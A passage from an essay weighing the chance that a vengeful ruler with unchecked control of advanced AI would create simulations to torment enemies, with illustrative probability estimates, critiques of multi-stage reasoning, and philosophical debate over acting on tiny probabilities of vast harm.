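One reader responded by imagining a magic wand that abolishes fanaticism. The reader argued that it would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, because the Mongols wanted an empire and did not need to believe their enemies were evil. They could kill so many people because they had found a far better way to fight. On this view, imbalance of power is the real cause of atrocities, and the remedy is to enable weaker people to fight back.

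Althaus and his co-authors reply that mere conquerors have no reason to want endless suffering and would in principle accept a compromise. They also point to the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was extraordinarily dominant and wars between states were rare. That is only one period, and it included the Rwandan genocide. The critic's best argument is that nobody can guarantee that a powerful agent will stay benevolent. Keeping it benevolent requires other people to have the power to correct it against its will.

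Other critics think the focus on fanatics is too lenient on respectable governments. In *long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a forum discussion of the essay, an Indonesian sociologist points to the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged while presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone. Althaus's side answers that fanatical anti-communism drove those killings, and that US officials had to hide their part because it violated their country's principles. The point about secrecy is fair, but if a liberal government's crimes count as fanaticism whenever they are bad enough, the claim that fanaticism explains most atrocities is partly true by definition.

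The count of atrocities also can't show which trait matters for punishment simulations. It starts in 1800, which leaves out the Mongols and most of the Atlantic slave trade. It also measures deaths, and a regime can kill millions without wanting any of them to suffer. Althaus and his co-authors have the better argument on the narrower question of who would keep a defeated enemy in torment, because an imbalance of power gives a ruler the opportunity to do this but no reason to.

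The critic may still be right about the remedy. Building a punishment simulation requires both a cruel wish and the power to act on it, so halving the chance of either would halve the danger. Someone's power is also easier to observe than their secret wishes.

Much depends, however, on how power is divided. Suppose each ruler has a 5 percent chance of being cruel in the relevant way. If one ruler controls the whole world, the chance that it is under a cruel ruler is 5 percent. If 20 independent rulers each control a twentieth, the chance that at least one of them is cruel rises to 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰), although the average share of the world under cruel rulers is still 5 percent. Dividing power reduces that share only if the other rulers can restrain the cruel ones.

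### Multiplying the chances

A rough calculation combines the premises by assuming premise 3, that simulated people can suffer, and multiplying the probabilities of four other conditions. The numbers are invented to show how sensitive the result is to the inputs, and they are not forecasts.

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| One person or small group gains unchecked control of advanced AI | 0.05 | 0.2 |
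| That holder of power wants enemies to suffer for its own sake | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| The wish extends to simulated people | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Nothing stops the holder from acting on it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All four | 0.0000375, or about 1 in 27,000 | 0.0126, or about 1 in 80 |

The high result is 336 times the low one, although no single guess differs between the two by more than a factor of six. Giving premise 3 only a 50 percent chance would halve both results.

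As in the five-premise argument, each number is conditional on the steps above it. So the second number is the share of cruel people among those who would end up with unchecked control of AI, which may be very different from their share of the public. The third number covers only people who already want their enemies' suffering for its own sake. If a fifth of them were sadists, and half of those sadists would accept a simulated victim, the number would be at least 0.1. The low guess of 0.05 therefore looks too low, unless sadists are rare even in this group.

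If cruel people are more likely than others to succeed in seizing power, the winner is more likely to be cruel than a typical competitor is. Suppose 2 percent of the people competing for control are cruel in the relevant way, and each of them is five times as likely to win as each of the others. The chance that the winner is cruel is then 0.02 × 5 ÷ (0.02 × 5 + 0.98), or about 9 percent. Someone who used the 2 percent figure would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than four. If cruelty instead made people less likely to win, for example by driving away allies, the 2 percent figure would overestimate the danger.

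Errors in the guesses may also be correlated, since a person who is too optimistic about human nature may set several of the numbers too low. Suppose the low and high columns are equally likely to be right. The average of their final results is about 1 in 160, but averaging the guesses at each step and then multiplying gives only about 1 in 520. The second method treats the errors as independent, so it understates the chance that all the high guesses are right together.

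### How long chains mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, and so a 2 percent chance overall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, points out in *the multiple stage fallacy* that after Trump had passed four stages, the same method gave him a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. Yudkowsky thinks Silver failed to imagine how much he would learn about Trump's strength from seeing him pass the early stages.

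Yudkowsky describes two other mistakes. People overlook alternative routes to the same result, and they prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. He advises against the method altogether. He had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely. He wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems reasonable, since multiplying conditional probabilities is sound and the mistakes come from how people do it.

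A preference for moderate probabilities can inflate the result of a short chain too. Few people would write 0.0001 for any step in the table, because it seems overconfident. If the true chance that a ruler's wish extends to simulations were 0.0001, even the low guess would be 500 times too high.

A long list of vivid scenarios can make a remote danger look likely, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues. Someone could list ten mutually exclusive ways for a punishment simulation to come about and give each a 2 percent chance, for a total of 20 percent. If the right figure for each were 0.2 percent, the total should have been 2 percent.

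The whole argument could also be wrong, and no single number reflects that possibility. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

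The same reasoning changes the low column much more than the high one. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the four-step argument is badly flawed, and that if it is, the chance of a punishment simulation is 1 in 1,000. The low estimate rises from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 4,300, while the high one falls slightly, from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 97. These inputs are invented too, but they show why a very low estimate needs a very reliable argument behind it. Speculation about future dictators is surely less reliable than published biomedical research. Ord and colleagues cite work suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

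### A small chance of vast suffering

Some people would take the danger seriously even at 1 in 27,000, because they multiply the size of a harm by its probability. The thousand fast copies of one prisoner described earlier would together experience 100 million years of imprisonment in a century. By this method, a 1 in 27,000 chance of that is equivalent to about 3,750 years of certain imprisonment. More copies would raise the figure without limit.

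Kosonen notes in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that most people would accept that a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives may be better than saving one life for certain. The same arithmetic favours a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives over saving one for certain, which would mean letting someone die for almost no chance of success. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles "fanaticism", though the term has nothing to do with fanatical ideologies.

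The view is hard to avoid because each step towards it looks sensible. In one of Kosonen's examples, the devil offers a dying person a 99.9 percent chance of ten happy years instead of one, with immediate death otherwise. He then keeps offering ten times as many years at a slightly lower chance. Every offer looks good, but someone who accepts 50,000 of them will almost certainly die at once. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for giving weight to tiny chances of enormous benefits.

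Others refuse to let tiny chances dominate their decisions. They may hold that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, or treat very small probabilities as zero. The problem with a cut-off is that the result depends on how the risk is divided. Someone who ignored every risk below 1 in 10,000 would still worry about a 1 in 80 chance of a punishment simulation. But if that risk were spread evenly over 200 countries, each country's share would be about 1 in 16,000, and the same person could ignore every one. Kosonen concludes that the debate remains unresolved. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) suggests a middle position in which reason requires neither taking such gambles nor refusing them.

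*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take warnings about it seriously. The usual objection is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward for his wallet. If tiny chances count, the victim should pay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply would also cover a 1 in 80 chance of a punishment simulation, and arguably a 1 in 27,000 chance. Governments spend large sums on assessing asteroid impacts, though Ord and colleagues put the yearly chance of a large one at about one in a billion.

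For someone deciding whether to work on the problem, the relevant probabilities are much smaller. If a campaign removed one thousandth of the risk, its chance of making the difference would be about 1 in 80,000 on the high guesses and 1 in 27 million on the low ones. Tarsney compares such choices to voting, which many people think worthwhile even though a single vote only slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning. But voters know which candidate their vote will help, whereas a campaign against punishment simulations might give a vengeful ruler the idea. If the campaign were as likely to cause a simulation as to prevent one, it would have no expected benefit, however vast the suffering at stake.
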